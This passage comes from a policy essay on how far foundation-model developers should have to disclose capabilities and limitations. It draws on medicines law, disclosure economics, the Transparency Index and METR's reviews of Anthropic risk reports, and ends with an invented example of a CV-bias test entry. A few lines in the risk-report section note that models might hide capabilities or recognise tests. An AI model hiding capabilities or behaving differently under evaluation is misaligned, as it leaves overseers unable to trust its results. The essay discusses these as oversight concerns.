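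| Medicines law, established | Approved uses on the label, with monitoring of all uses | Intended for approval, known for side effects from any use | Usually the patient; in Germany, the maker if the patient used the drug as intended |

### Where the comparison with a general model fails

Medicines law can treat intended and unintended uses differently because a medicine has a defined use. A regulator can use a description such as "adults with type 2 diabetes, 500 milligrams twice a day" to decide which patients to study, and a doctor can use it to recognize when a prescription is off-label. A general model has no use defined this precisely. If its developer lists "data analysis" as an intended use, it is unclear whether that includes ranking applicants from a spreadsheet of their qualifications. The developer also has no obvious group of users for whom to calculate a rate of harm, whereas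 a drug company can report that a side effect affects one in 1,000 patients with a given condition.

A drug company has to persuade a regulator that its claims about a drug's intended use are true before it can sell the drug. No regulator approves a foundation model's list of intended uses in this way, and the developer can usually shorten the list whenever it likes. Readers can therefore infer much less from an intended use listed in a model's documentation than from one on a drug's label.

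Side effects are also easier to notice than many of a model's failures. A patient who develops heart trouble sees a doctor, who can ask about medicines and report a suspicion. If a CV ranker places a woman 40th instead of 4th, she receives an ordinary rejection and probably never learns that software was involved. The bias appears only when someone compares many applicants, so a reporting system that relied on individual complaints would miss most of it.

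A pill has the same chemical composition at every pharmacy, so evidence about a medicine can accumulate over decades. But evidence about hiring bias in one version of a model may not apply to the next.

Product liability law has a different problem because many models cause harm through what they write. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the incorrect advice was a service and not part of the physical paper. The new directive covers software but still excludes information as such, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is a defect in the software or just information.

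Unlike a drug company, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can often see how customers use its product, within the limits of privacy law and its contracts. It could, for example, search its usage records for people ranking job applicants and then test the model on that task. A developer whose customers run the model on their own computers has no such records and would depend on reports from customers, much as a drug company depends on reports from doctors.

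## Does incomplete knowledge justify limiting disclosure to intended capabilities?

Incomplete knowledge is a good reason not to make developers disclose everything about a model, but it does not justify silence about what they have already found or could easily find. There are better arguments for limiting disclosure to intended capabilities. The most serious, from economics, is that developers who must disclose whatever they find may decide to look less.

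### The missing step

Lewiatan went straight from a fact about developers' knowledge to a conclusion about their intentions. To connect the two, the argument needs a principle in between:

1. Developers do not fully know what their models can and cannot do.
2. The law should not oblige anyone to disclose what they cannot know.
3. So developers should have to disclose only intended capabilities and limitations.

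Developers cannot know everything a foundation model can do, since no amount of testing can rule a capability out. They also should not have to disclose a defect that nobody could have discovered, since they could not have warned customers about it.

Together, the claim and the principle exclude a complete scope. They do not lead to an intended scope, because "do not know" and "cannot know" are different things, and neither is the same as "did not intend". Some facts about the model in the CV tool illustrate this:

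| Fact about the model | Did the developer intend it? | Could the developer disclose it at release? |
|---|---|---|
| It summarises long documents well | Yes | Yes, from its test results |
| It marks down CVs with career gaps, as an engineer has noticed | No | Yes |
| It favours one gender when the prompt includes realistic details about the employer | No | Yes, after a test with paired CVs |
| It can infer illnesses, using a prompting technique that somebody invents three years later | No | No |
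| It writes clumsy Finnish, although the developer meant it to write well and never checked | No, the developer intended the opposite | Yes, after a simple test |

The inference of illnesses is the only one of these examples that the developer cannot know about. Limiting disclosure to intended capabilities would also allow the developer to say nothing about career gaps and gender bias, and would require it to describe a capability in Finnish that the model does not have. Developers can be ignorant of both intended and unintended capabilities, so their ignorance does not justify limiting disclosure to the intended ones.

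Intention is probably a useful substitute for knowledge, because developers mostly test what they intend a model to do. But if knowledge is what matters, a law can refer to it directly. Lewiatan's own redraft did this for risks by referring to "identified" and "known" risks, and it kept Parliament's requirement of "appropriate design, testing and analysis". Lewiatan therefore accepted a scope for risks close to what developers know, but did not explain why the scope for capabilities and limitations should be narrower.

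### What is an intended limitation?

Customers need to know about restrictions that the developer built in, and the developer can easily describe them because it chose them. But if "intended limitations" means only these restrictions, the duty to disclose them does not cover any failures, because nobody intends a model to misread a bar chart or rank a strong applicant below a weak one.

Even a designed restriction may not work as intended. A model that usually refuses medical advice might give it when a user asks for a short story about a doctor. A company that builds a booking service for clinics needs to know how often this happens, which it can't learn from what the developer intended. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies often disclose which safeguards they use, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclose evaluations of how well those safeguards work.

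The phrase could also mean weaknesses at intended tasks. A developer that lists translation as an intended use would then have to disclose that its model translates Finnish badly. This duty would be more useful, but the developer did not intend these weaknesses either, and it does not know all of them. A legislator would have to limit the duty to weaknesses the developer knows about or could reasonably discover to make it workable. The word "intended" would then serve only to exclude other tasks, such as hiring, and developers' incomplete knowledge is no reason to exclude them.

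If "intended" applies only to capabilities, developers would have to disclose every limitation, which is the complete scope Lewiatan was trying to avoid. The phrase therefore needs a different justification from the one Lewiatan gave.

### Legal certainty

An intended scope is easy to check because a developer can compare its documentation with its own plans and advertisements. A known scope is harder to check. If an engineer notices the penalty for career gaps, mentions it to two colleagues in a chat and later leaves the company, it is debatable whether the company still knows about the penalty. A discoverable scope is even less certain, because a court may decide years later which tests the developer should have run, and a test looks more obvious once somebody has found the flaw.

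But a developer's intentions can be just as hard to determine. Unlike the maker of a tin opener, a developer sells a general model partly because customers will find uses the developer has not thought of. Its departments may also disagree. The sales team might demonstrate the model to recruiters while the lawyers write terms that discourage using it for hiring. And because the developer writes the list of intended uses, it can settle any doubtful case by leaving that use out. This gives the developer certainty but takes it away from the small firm, which still has to tell employers about foreseeable problems with its tool.

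Sellers who can choose what to write often give little useful detail. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a questionnaire that American state and local governments use to ask AI vendors about their products. Vendors answer its 23 questions in their own words. The researchers read 39 completed questionnaires and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. The officials wanted information for assessing risks, but vendors often treated the questionnaire as marketing or a harmless formality, and many answers lacked the detail about design and testing that officials needed. The interviewed vendors worked for companies with at most 200 employees and answered voluntarily, so a large developer with a legal duty might give more useful detail. But a duty to disclose only intended capabilities would leave that developer similar freedom over what to include.

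Even governments that opposed binding rules on foundation models wanted developers to disclose more than intended uses. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, the three countries proposed that developers publish technical data sheets with intended uses and the results of bias studies, which show how a model behaves regardless of what its developer intended.

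A legislator can also make a known scope more certain without mentioning intention. For example, the duty could cover only findings that the developer has recorded and that could affect a customer's product. The engineer's chat message might fall outside this rule, but a test report or a customer's complaint would not. (The rule would have to stop developers from avoiding written records on purpose.)

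### Control over how people use the model

France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology itself, Agence Europe reports. If so, the company that chooses the application should have the duties, because it controls the source of the risk.

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes a more detailed division of the work based on four criteria: who controls the relevant part of the AI, who can foresee the harm, who benefits economically, and who has the skills and resources to act. When it is unclear who should fix a problem, he suggests asking who controls that aspect of the model and can address it.

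For the CV tool, these criteria point in several directions:

- The developer controls the training data and the built-in safeguards. The small firm controls the prompt and the format of the CVs, and the employer decides whether a person reviews the ranking.
- Teichmann thinks that developers can foresee general dangers, such as disinformation or malware, while an employer that uses AI for hiring should foresee discrimination.
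- All three companies benefit from the tool.
- The developer has researchers and computing power to probe the model for bias. Only the firm and its customers can check the ranking on their own applicants.

This supports giving the small firm and the employer a large share of the responsibility for reducing risks, but it does not support telling them less. The firm could avoid the penalty for career gaps by removing employment dates from CVs before the model processes them, but only if it knows about the penalty. The more a law relies on customers to control risks, the more information they need from the developer. In Teichmann's own division of labour, the provider discloses "known accuracy limits", the company that builds the product validates it for the application, and the deployer monitors it in use.

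The argument from control is more convincing against a duty to run particular tests than against a duty to disclose what the developer already knows. A developer cannot test every application, and the customer usually understands its own application better. Teichmann also uses control to explain why the AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models, who cannot control downstream use. But these developers can still publish what they learned before release along with the parameters.

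### The cost to small developers

In *Grassroots innovation in open models*, Stability AI warned that a sophisticated company with a compliance department might meet the proposed duties, but that the everyday developers and independent researchers who share, use and improve thousands of open models probably could not. Stability AI wanted duties to be proportionate to a model's actual or intended use, which is broader than intended use alone because it includes uses the developer never planned.

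The burden of disclosure depends mostly on how much a developer has to investigate. A researcher who has run four tests on a small model can write down the results in an hour. A known scope is therefore easy for small developers to meet, and may even be easier for them than for a large company that has to collect findings from thousands of employees. A discoverable scope could be burdensome, but what counts as reasonable investigation can depend on the developer's size. Teichmann notes that the AI Act already calls for simpler compliance for small companies. Microsoft (2023) instead proposed proportional requirements for foundation models that nobody deploys commercially, which would protect hobbyists without letting a large company omit what it knows.

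When a developer does not run a test, its customers may have to. Suppose a good test of gender bias in CV ranking costs €20,000, and 50 firms build hiring tools on the same model. If the developer runs the test once and shares the result, the total cost is €20,000, compared with €1 million if every firm runs it separately. Many firms could not afford the test and would go without it. Each firm would still need to check its own prompt and data, but this would cost much less if the firm already knew what to look for.

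### Fear of liability and of competitors

A developer may be more cautious about what it writes if it fears that customers will quote its list of failures in court, or that a regulator will fine it for leaving something off the list. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret an answer affected what vendors were willing to share. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may also be reluctant to disclose stress test results that suggest their safeguards are inadequate.

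Liability for hiding bad news can lead companies to disclose less good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled companies that investors can sue for such omissions. The threat of lawsuits made silence reassuring to investors, so the companies had less need to publish their successes. But Marinovic and Varas also found that stricter law can be an efficient way to get more information to investors, especially when the information is commercially sensitive.

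Limiting disclosure to intended capabilities would remove developers' fear of being penalised for omissions by making many omissions lawful. A *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people who disclose problems in good faith, addresses the same fear without losing the information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants supported this approach and warned that without such protection, developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Limiting disclosure would also give developers little protection from claims for harm caused by their models. If a dangerous defect was discoverable, the developer may still be liable under product liability law, even if no disclosure rule required it to mention the defect.

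Disclosure can also help rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how a laboratory decides whether to warn the public when it has evidence that its AI system has a dangerous capability. A warning lets others defend themselves, for example by patching their software, but it is also evidence to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, and the competitor may speed up its own research in response. In this model, the most advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often than less advanced ones.

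Ding's result is theoretical, and he says that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview affected OpenAI's release schedule. If public warnings do make rivals accelerate, developers have a reason to choose carefully who receives them. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel for warnings can sharply reduce the chance that a public warning makes the rival accelerate. But this is not a reason to limit disclosure to intended capabilities, because rivals can learn just as much about a developer's progress from those, and developers advertise them anyway. A competitor would also learn little about the race to build better models from hearing that a model penalises career gaps.

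### Which information do customers need most?

Disclosure limited to intended capabilities would mostly give customers information they already have. Developers advertise these capabilities, and customers can often confirm them in an afternoon. Capabilities that a developer knows about but did not intend can be more important. For example, a company that gives a model access to its internal network needs to know that the model can write exploits, whether or not anyone trained it to.

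Customers may not think to ask about these things. The economists Li, Peitz and Zhao found that in markets where some buyers do not know that a product has a harmful attribute, mandatory disclosure makes those buyers better off, as long as the rule does not change which companies enter the market. They also distinguish telling buyers that an ingredient is harmful from telling them how much of it a product contains. Even a one-line warning about career gaps would help the small firm, because it could then measure the penalty with its own prompt.

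However, longer documents do not always lead to better decisions. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked people to complete tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of low quality. One group learned nothing about the systems, a second saw each system's accuracy, and a third also saw a score for the quality of its data, which represented how well the system would generalise.

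Accuracy scores alone helped people avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. People who saw both scores also avoided bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Their results were about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. The researchers tested full disclosure only in a market with many bad systems, and their participants were not companies with lawyers and engineers. Still, the experiment suggests that disclosure works best when readers can act on it. A legislator who wants shorter documents should therefore select findings by their relevance to customers, which is hard to judge from the developer's intentions.

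### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If developers must disclose only the capabilities they intended, disclosure of anything else is voluntary. Economists have long compared voluntary and mandatory disclosure, and some of their results favour voluntary disclosure.

The classic argument that sellers will disclose quality without a law requiring it assumes that they know the quality of their own products. The seller of the best product discloses its quality to stand out. The second-best seller now looks worse if it says nothing, so it discloses too, and this continues until only the seller of the worst product stays silent. Buyers therefore take silence as a sign of low quality. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, call this "unraveling" and credit the result to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published it separately in 1981.

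But a developer has to test its model to learn its quality. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that this need for testing can reverse the effect of a disclosure law: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a buyer if it is sound and 40 if it has a hidden flaw. One model in five has the flaw. A perfectly reliable test for the flaw costs the developer 2. Buyers cannot see whether the developer has run the test, and they pay whatever they expect the model to be worth.

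If the law requires developers to disclose test results but not to test, buyers assume that a developer with no results has not tested. They pay

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88.

A developer that tests its model will sell it for 100 if it is sound and 40 if it is flawed. The average is 88, the same as the price of an untested model. The test costs 2, which leaves the developer with 86, so no developer tests.

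Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary. If buyers still paid 88 for a model without results, a developer could test its model, then sell it for 100 if it was sound, or withhold the results and sell it for 88 if it was flawed. It would earn 97.6 on average, or 95.6 after paying for the test. Every developer would therefore test, and those with sound models would publish the results. Buyers would soon realise that only flawed models come without results and would pay only 40 for them. A developer that skipped the test would then also get 40, while one that tested would still average 86 after paying for the test.

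The best argument for limiting disclosure to intended capabilities is that developers might stop looking for unintended flaws if they had to disclose every one they found. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings.

Information about a flaw becomes useful when somebody can act on it, but in this example the tests only change prices. Developers spend 2 per model to find out which models are flawed, and buyers still use those models with the flaws unfixed.

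### How the result changes when buyers can respond

Suppose that a buyer who knows about the flaw can cure it for 10, perhaps by removing dates from CVs, and that a buyer who does not know about it cannot. A model with a disclosed flaw is now worth 90. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests earns

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 − 2 = 96,

compared with 88 for a developer that does not. Testing pays again, even though the developer has to disclose bad results.

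More generally, testing pays under mandatory disclosure if

p(L − c) > k,

where p is the chance of a flaw, L is the loss it causes if nobody cures it, c is the cost of the cure and k is the cost of the test. In the example, L is 60, so testing pays as long as the cure costs less than 50. Many problems with general models do have cheap cures. OpenAI, for instance, substantially reduced one of its models' bad habits, failing to mention missing files, by adding instructions.

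Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop another assumption. In their model, some companies can test cheaply and others cannot, so silence may simply mean that a company does not know. Suppose that 50 developers out of 100 can test for 2, and that for the rest a test would cost 50. With voluntary disclosure and no cure, the first 50 test their models. Forty publish good results, and ten find a flaw and keep quiet. Buyers see 60 silent developers, of which 50 have not tested, and pay the average value of their models:

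(50 × 88 + 10 × 40) / 60 = 80.

A developer that knows its model is flawed can therefore sell it for 80 instead of 40. Polinsky and Shavell write that such companies "ride on the coattails" of those that do not know whether their models are flawed.

Whether voluntary or mandatory disclosure is better then depends on how easily customers can cure the flaw. The table shows what the 50 developers with the cheap test would do:

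| Cost of curing a disclosed flaw | Developers must disclose results | Developers may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | They test, because this earns 96 instead of 88, and disclose any flaw | They test and disclose any flaw, because buyers pay 90 for a flawed model that they can cure |
| 30 | They test, because this earns 92 instead of 88, and disclose any flaw | They test but hide any flaw, because a flawed model sells for 70 with disclosure and 80 without |
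| No cure | They do not test, because this would earn 86 instead of 88 | They test but hide any flaw, because a flawed model sells for 40 with disclosure and 80 without |

A duty to disclose is most useful for flaws that customers can fix at a moderate cost, because developers would otherwise hide them. It backfires for flaws that customers can do nothing about. Even for those flaws, though, buyers learn only which models are sound when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell show that this information can be worth more to society than the bad news that stays hidden, but they found no simple rule for when it is.

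### Does this apply to foundation models?

Voluntary disclosure encourages testing only if buyers notice what a seller leaves out and hold it against the seller. Dranove and Jin list the conditions for this, including that quality has one clear dimension, disclosure is free and buyers draw rational conclusions when a seller does not disclose. A foundation model has thousands of relevant qualities, and a buyer who reads a 200-page system card with no section on career gaps is unlikely to conclude that the model penalises people who have them.

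The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, yet customers still buy their models. A developer therefore loses little by not disclosing an unintended flaw, so limiting required disclosure to intended capabilities may lead developers neither to disclose such flaws nor to run extra tests.

Developers also test to improve their models, and some have a legal duty to look for systemic risks. They learn other things by accident or from customers' complaints. A duty to disclose what they learn in these ways cannot discourage testing, although it might discourage employees from writing it down.

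In *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024) model a company that can investigate its supplier's social and environmental impacts. If the company does not already know about the impacts, the market learns most when the company can investigate unobserved and disclose voluntarily, because this gives it a reason to investigate. If the company already knows, Wong and colleagues recommend open investigation and mandatory disclosure. For a foundation model, this suggests a firm duty to disclose what the developer already knows, and more caution about duties that depend on further investigation.

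Liability also changes the incentives. If a developer must compensate customers for any harm, it benefits when they take precautions. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that such a company would want to disclose even bad news. This incentive would be less helpful to rejected job applicants, because they are not the developer's customers and can rarely claim under product liability law.

The market also undervalues tests that protect these applicants. An employer with 200 good applicants loses little if the tool wrongly rejects one who took two years off to care for a parent, so it will pay very little extra for a model without this flaw, even though the flaw matters a great deal to the applicant. In the formula above, L includes only losses that affect the price. If most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, the developer may have no financial reason to test under either disclosure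 rule.

### What would a duty to test add, and what would it cost?

If a law requires testing as well as disclosure, a developer can't skip testing to avoid having to disclose bad results. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make disclosure mandatory, because disclosure could then no longer discourage testing.

A duty to test would also help when a test is worth more to society than to the company. Polinsky and Shavell show that under mandatory disclosure, a company gains only half the social value of the information if demand is linear, meaning that each one-unit rise in price reduces sales by the same amount. If a test cost 2 and was worth 3 to society, the company would gain only 1.5 and would not run it. The gap is larger if the flaw mainly hurts people who are not buyers.

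Regulators cannot set perfect testing rules, however, because they do not know which tests are worthwhile or what the tests cost each company. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A required test for hiring bias could similarly cover gender but not career gaps, or English CVs but not Finnish ones.

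Companies also adapt to fixed tests. According to Dranove and Jin, public report cards on hospitals may have encouraged some of them to avoid the sickest patients, which improved their scores without improving their care. A developer could similarly concentrate on the biases in the required test and neglect the rest. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a different trick. If a developer knows how often a bad model passes a test by luck, it may submit many bad or borderline models. With a 5% chance of passing each time, at least one of 20 such models would pass with a probability of

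1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%,

if the results are independent.

Developers who choose their own tests may also disclose too little detail. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper, finds that sellers who choose what information to provide tend to offer simple pass/fail certificates. A regulator could make the market more efficient and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for a pass. But a certificate that a model is "fair" would be of limited use to the small firm, which needs to know how the model treats particular groups with particular kinds of CV.

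A discoverable scope avoids some of these problems because it requires a reasonable investigation without listing the tests in advance. But it also creates the legal uncertainty that makes developers prefer an intended scope. A legislator or court can reduce this uncertainty by comparing the cost of a test with the harm it would probably prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison for judging negligence.

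The number of people who would benefit makes a large difference to this comparison. Take the €20,000 test of gender bias again, and suppose it has a 10% chance of revealing a serious problem. If 50 firms would each save €10,000 by learning of the problem, the expected benefit is

0.1 × 50 × €10,000 = €50,000,

even before counting the benefit to applicants. The developer should run the test, whether or not it ever intended its model for hiring. If only one firm used the model for hiring, the expected benefit to that firm would be €1,000, and a cheaper test by the firm itself would make more sense, unless the likely harm to applicants was large enough to justify the full test.

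## How can a developer report what it does not know?

A developer can report the limits of its knowledge by stating the conditions of each test, the capabilities it could not rule out, and what it never tested. Even a thorough investigation helps customers little if the developer leaves these details out. Researchers and companies have been developing formats for such reports since 2019.

### From model cards to system cards

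In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a *model card* with every model they release. Under "intended use", the developer would name the uses and users it had in mind, as well as out-of-scope uses, for which a customer might mistakenly choose the model. The researchers took the idea of naming out-of-scope uses from the warning labels on food and toys.

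"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers report results separately for different groups of people, because an overall error rate can hide differences between them. Its sample card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When that model labelled a person as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

A list of out-of-scope uses is manageable for a smile detector because it has few uses, but the list for a general model would never end. Developers of the largest models now publish system cards, which describe tests, risks and safeguards at much greater length. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

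### Results, judgements and gaps

Readers can check a measured result only if they know how the developer obtained it and what its margin of error covers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a summary in Korean, reports that an index combining the models' benchmark scores rose by 15 points per year before October 2025 and by 29 points per year afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

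But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the interval would think a factor of 1.2 very unlikely, although the data allow it.

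Sometimes a developer has evidence of a dangerous capability but not enough to be sure. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do this but could no longer clearly rule it out. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

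Readers learn almost nothing from "we cannot rule it out" on its own, because no test can fully rule out a capability. Anthropic's statement was informative because it included comparisons. The company said it had been able to rule the danger out for all its earlier models, and could still do so for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day. It also said that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next, even stricter level of protection. Customers could therefore see roughly how far the company's doubt extended and what it had done about it.

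Such judgements become harder as tests become too easy. In August 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from AI that automates research as "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's risk report, Anthropic was noticeably less sure of that rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

Developers can also admit that they did not test something, and specific admissions are more useful. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several general doubts, such as that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. These warnings are reasonable, but they could apply to any recent model. METR was more specific about its own work. It disclosed that it had neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models,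 so readers can tell that its conclusions rest on Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic's staff.

If a developer skips a test because it thinks it can predict the result, it should at least disclose that. Mahajan, who criticized one assessment that did this, argues that when a model scores too high on automated tests for them to be informative, the developer can't just guess the results of tests with human participants instead of running them. Mahajan would accept either one quick test with people as a check or a clearer statement that the developer is unsure.

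### How much do developers disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, is the most systematic count of what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or clarify their disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

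After these corrections, the average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The steep drop since then is probably due in part to a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, half as many as the year before.

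Four indicators concern capabilities:

- whether the developer lists the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training
- whether it evaluated the model's capabilities before release and published the results on release
- whether it published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat those evaluations
- whether it measured and disclosed how far the test questions overlap with the training data.

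No company adequately disclosed the overlap, so customers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen.

The first indicator in effect requires developers to list only the capabilities they intended the model to have. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and the researchers came to think it useless to reward a developer for disclosing that its language model can do "text generation". Their stricter version produces more precise lists, but a developer can earn the point without mentioning any skill it did not aim for. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one such skill.

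The researchers merged limitations with risks, so limitations no longer have their own indicators. The first risk indicator covers risks the developer "considered" during development. If an engineer found by accident that a model gives lower scores to CVs with career gaps, the developer could probably leave that finding out of both lists and still get full marks for them.

The researchers do give credit in one case where a developer admits it does not know something. A developer that trains its model on another company's computers may not know how much energy the training used. It can now earn the point for energy use by saying so and naming the company that has the information. A similar rule for capabilities, giving developers a point for listing important uses they have not tested, would fill much of the gap.

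### What does outside review add?

Researchers using public documents can count what a developer discloses, but they rarely find out what the developer left out. In 2026, METR could find out what Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August risk report because Anthropic showed METR a private version.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than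 "less than two". According to Park, METR concluded that the public version had understated the evidence of acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

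Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which its staff had already written down. That uncertainty determined whether the company might be past its own threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

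In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also dropped one agreed check on how it divides its computing power while the work was under way.

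Even with the redactions, the public learned that an outside group had seen the evidence and disagreed with the company's wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all.

The value of a review depends on its terms, which vary a lot even between one reviewer and one company:

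- For a review of another section of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions.
- Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It could also test the model for ten business days. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.
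- For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but on the basis of other evidence, because it found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers can see what the company had first written.

A reviewer can learn something useful even from a developer's answers to a list of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. A firm with a dozen employees could send a developer ten questions and keep the answers, even though it could not spend eleven weeks examining the developer's internal records.

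### Updating after release

A developer may also discover that something it has already published was wrong. While preparing the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It then revised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. If a company overwrote the old rating without comment, customers who had relied on it would not find out that it had changed. The Transparency Index therefore has indicators for a public change log and a stated policy on model versions.

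Customers often notice problems first, because they use the model on material the developer has never seen. The Index gives a point to developers that offer a way to submit feedback and publish a summary of the main kinds they receive. If the small firm with the CV tool finds that the model misses half the work experience on two-column CVs, a useful report would include the model version, the prompt, the number of CVs checked and a few examples without personal data.

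The developer should then try to reproduce the failure. On the day the report arrives, before it has a result, it can truthfully publish a line such as "One customer has reported this problem, and we have not yet confirmed it." Another firm can then check its own CVs in an hour.

### A worked entry for the CV tool

The following entry shows what a developer could give the small firm. All the details and numbers are invented. For each comparison, the developer built 1,200 pairs of CVs that differed in only one respect and asked the model whether to invite each applicant to an interview.

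| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Version of 1 October 2026. Assessing single CVs for office jobs. |
| What the developer tested | The effect of a two-year career gap, and of a man's or woman's name. CVs in English and German, with each pair based on a different real CV. |
| How hard it looked | A one-line prompt for both comparisons, and for names also a longer prompt with the employer's name and text from its careers page. One instruction to ignore career gaps. One answer per CV, default reasoning setting, no fine-tuning. |
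| Result for career gaps | With a gap, the model recommended an interview less often, by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.2). With the instruction to ignore gaps, the difference was 3.0 points (1.0 to 5.0). |
| Result for names | With the longer prompt, women received a recommendation less often, by 4.0 points (2.0 to 6.0). With the one-line prompt, the difference was 0.2 points (−1.1 to 1.4). |
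| What it cannot rule out | A large penalty for older applicants. A pilot with only 40 pairs found a difference of 10 points (about −5 to 25). |
| What it did not test | Ethnicity, disability, scanned CVs, other languages, other kinds of job, and ranking many CVs in one request. |
| Next revision | With each new model version, within 30 days after the developer confirms a customer's report, and by 1 June 2027 at the latest. |

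To calculate these intervals, the developer counts only the pairs in which the model treated the two CVs differently. Let n be the number of pairs. In b of them, only the first CV got a recommendation, and in c of them only the second did. The difference d and its standard error s are

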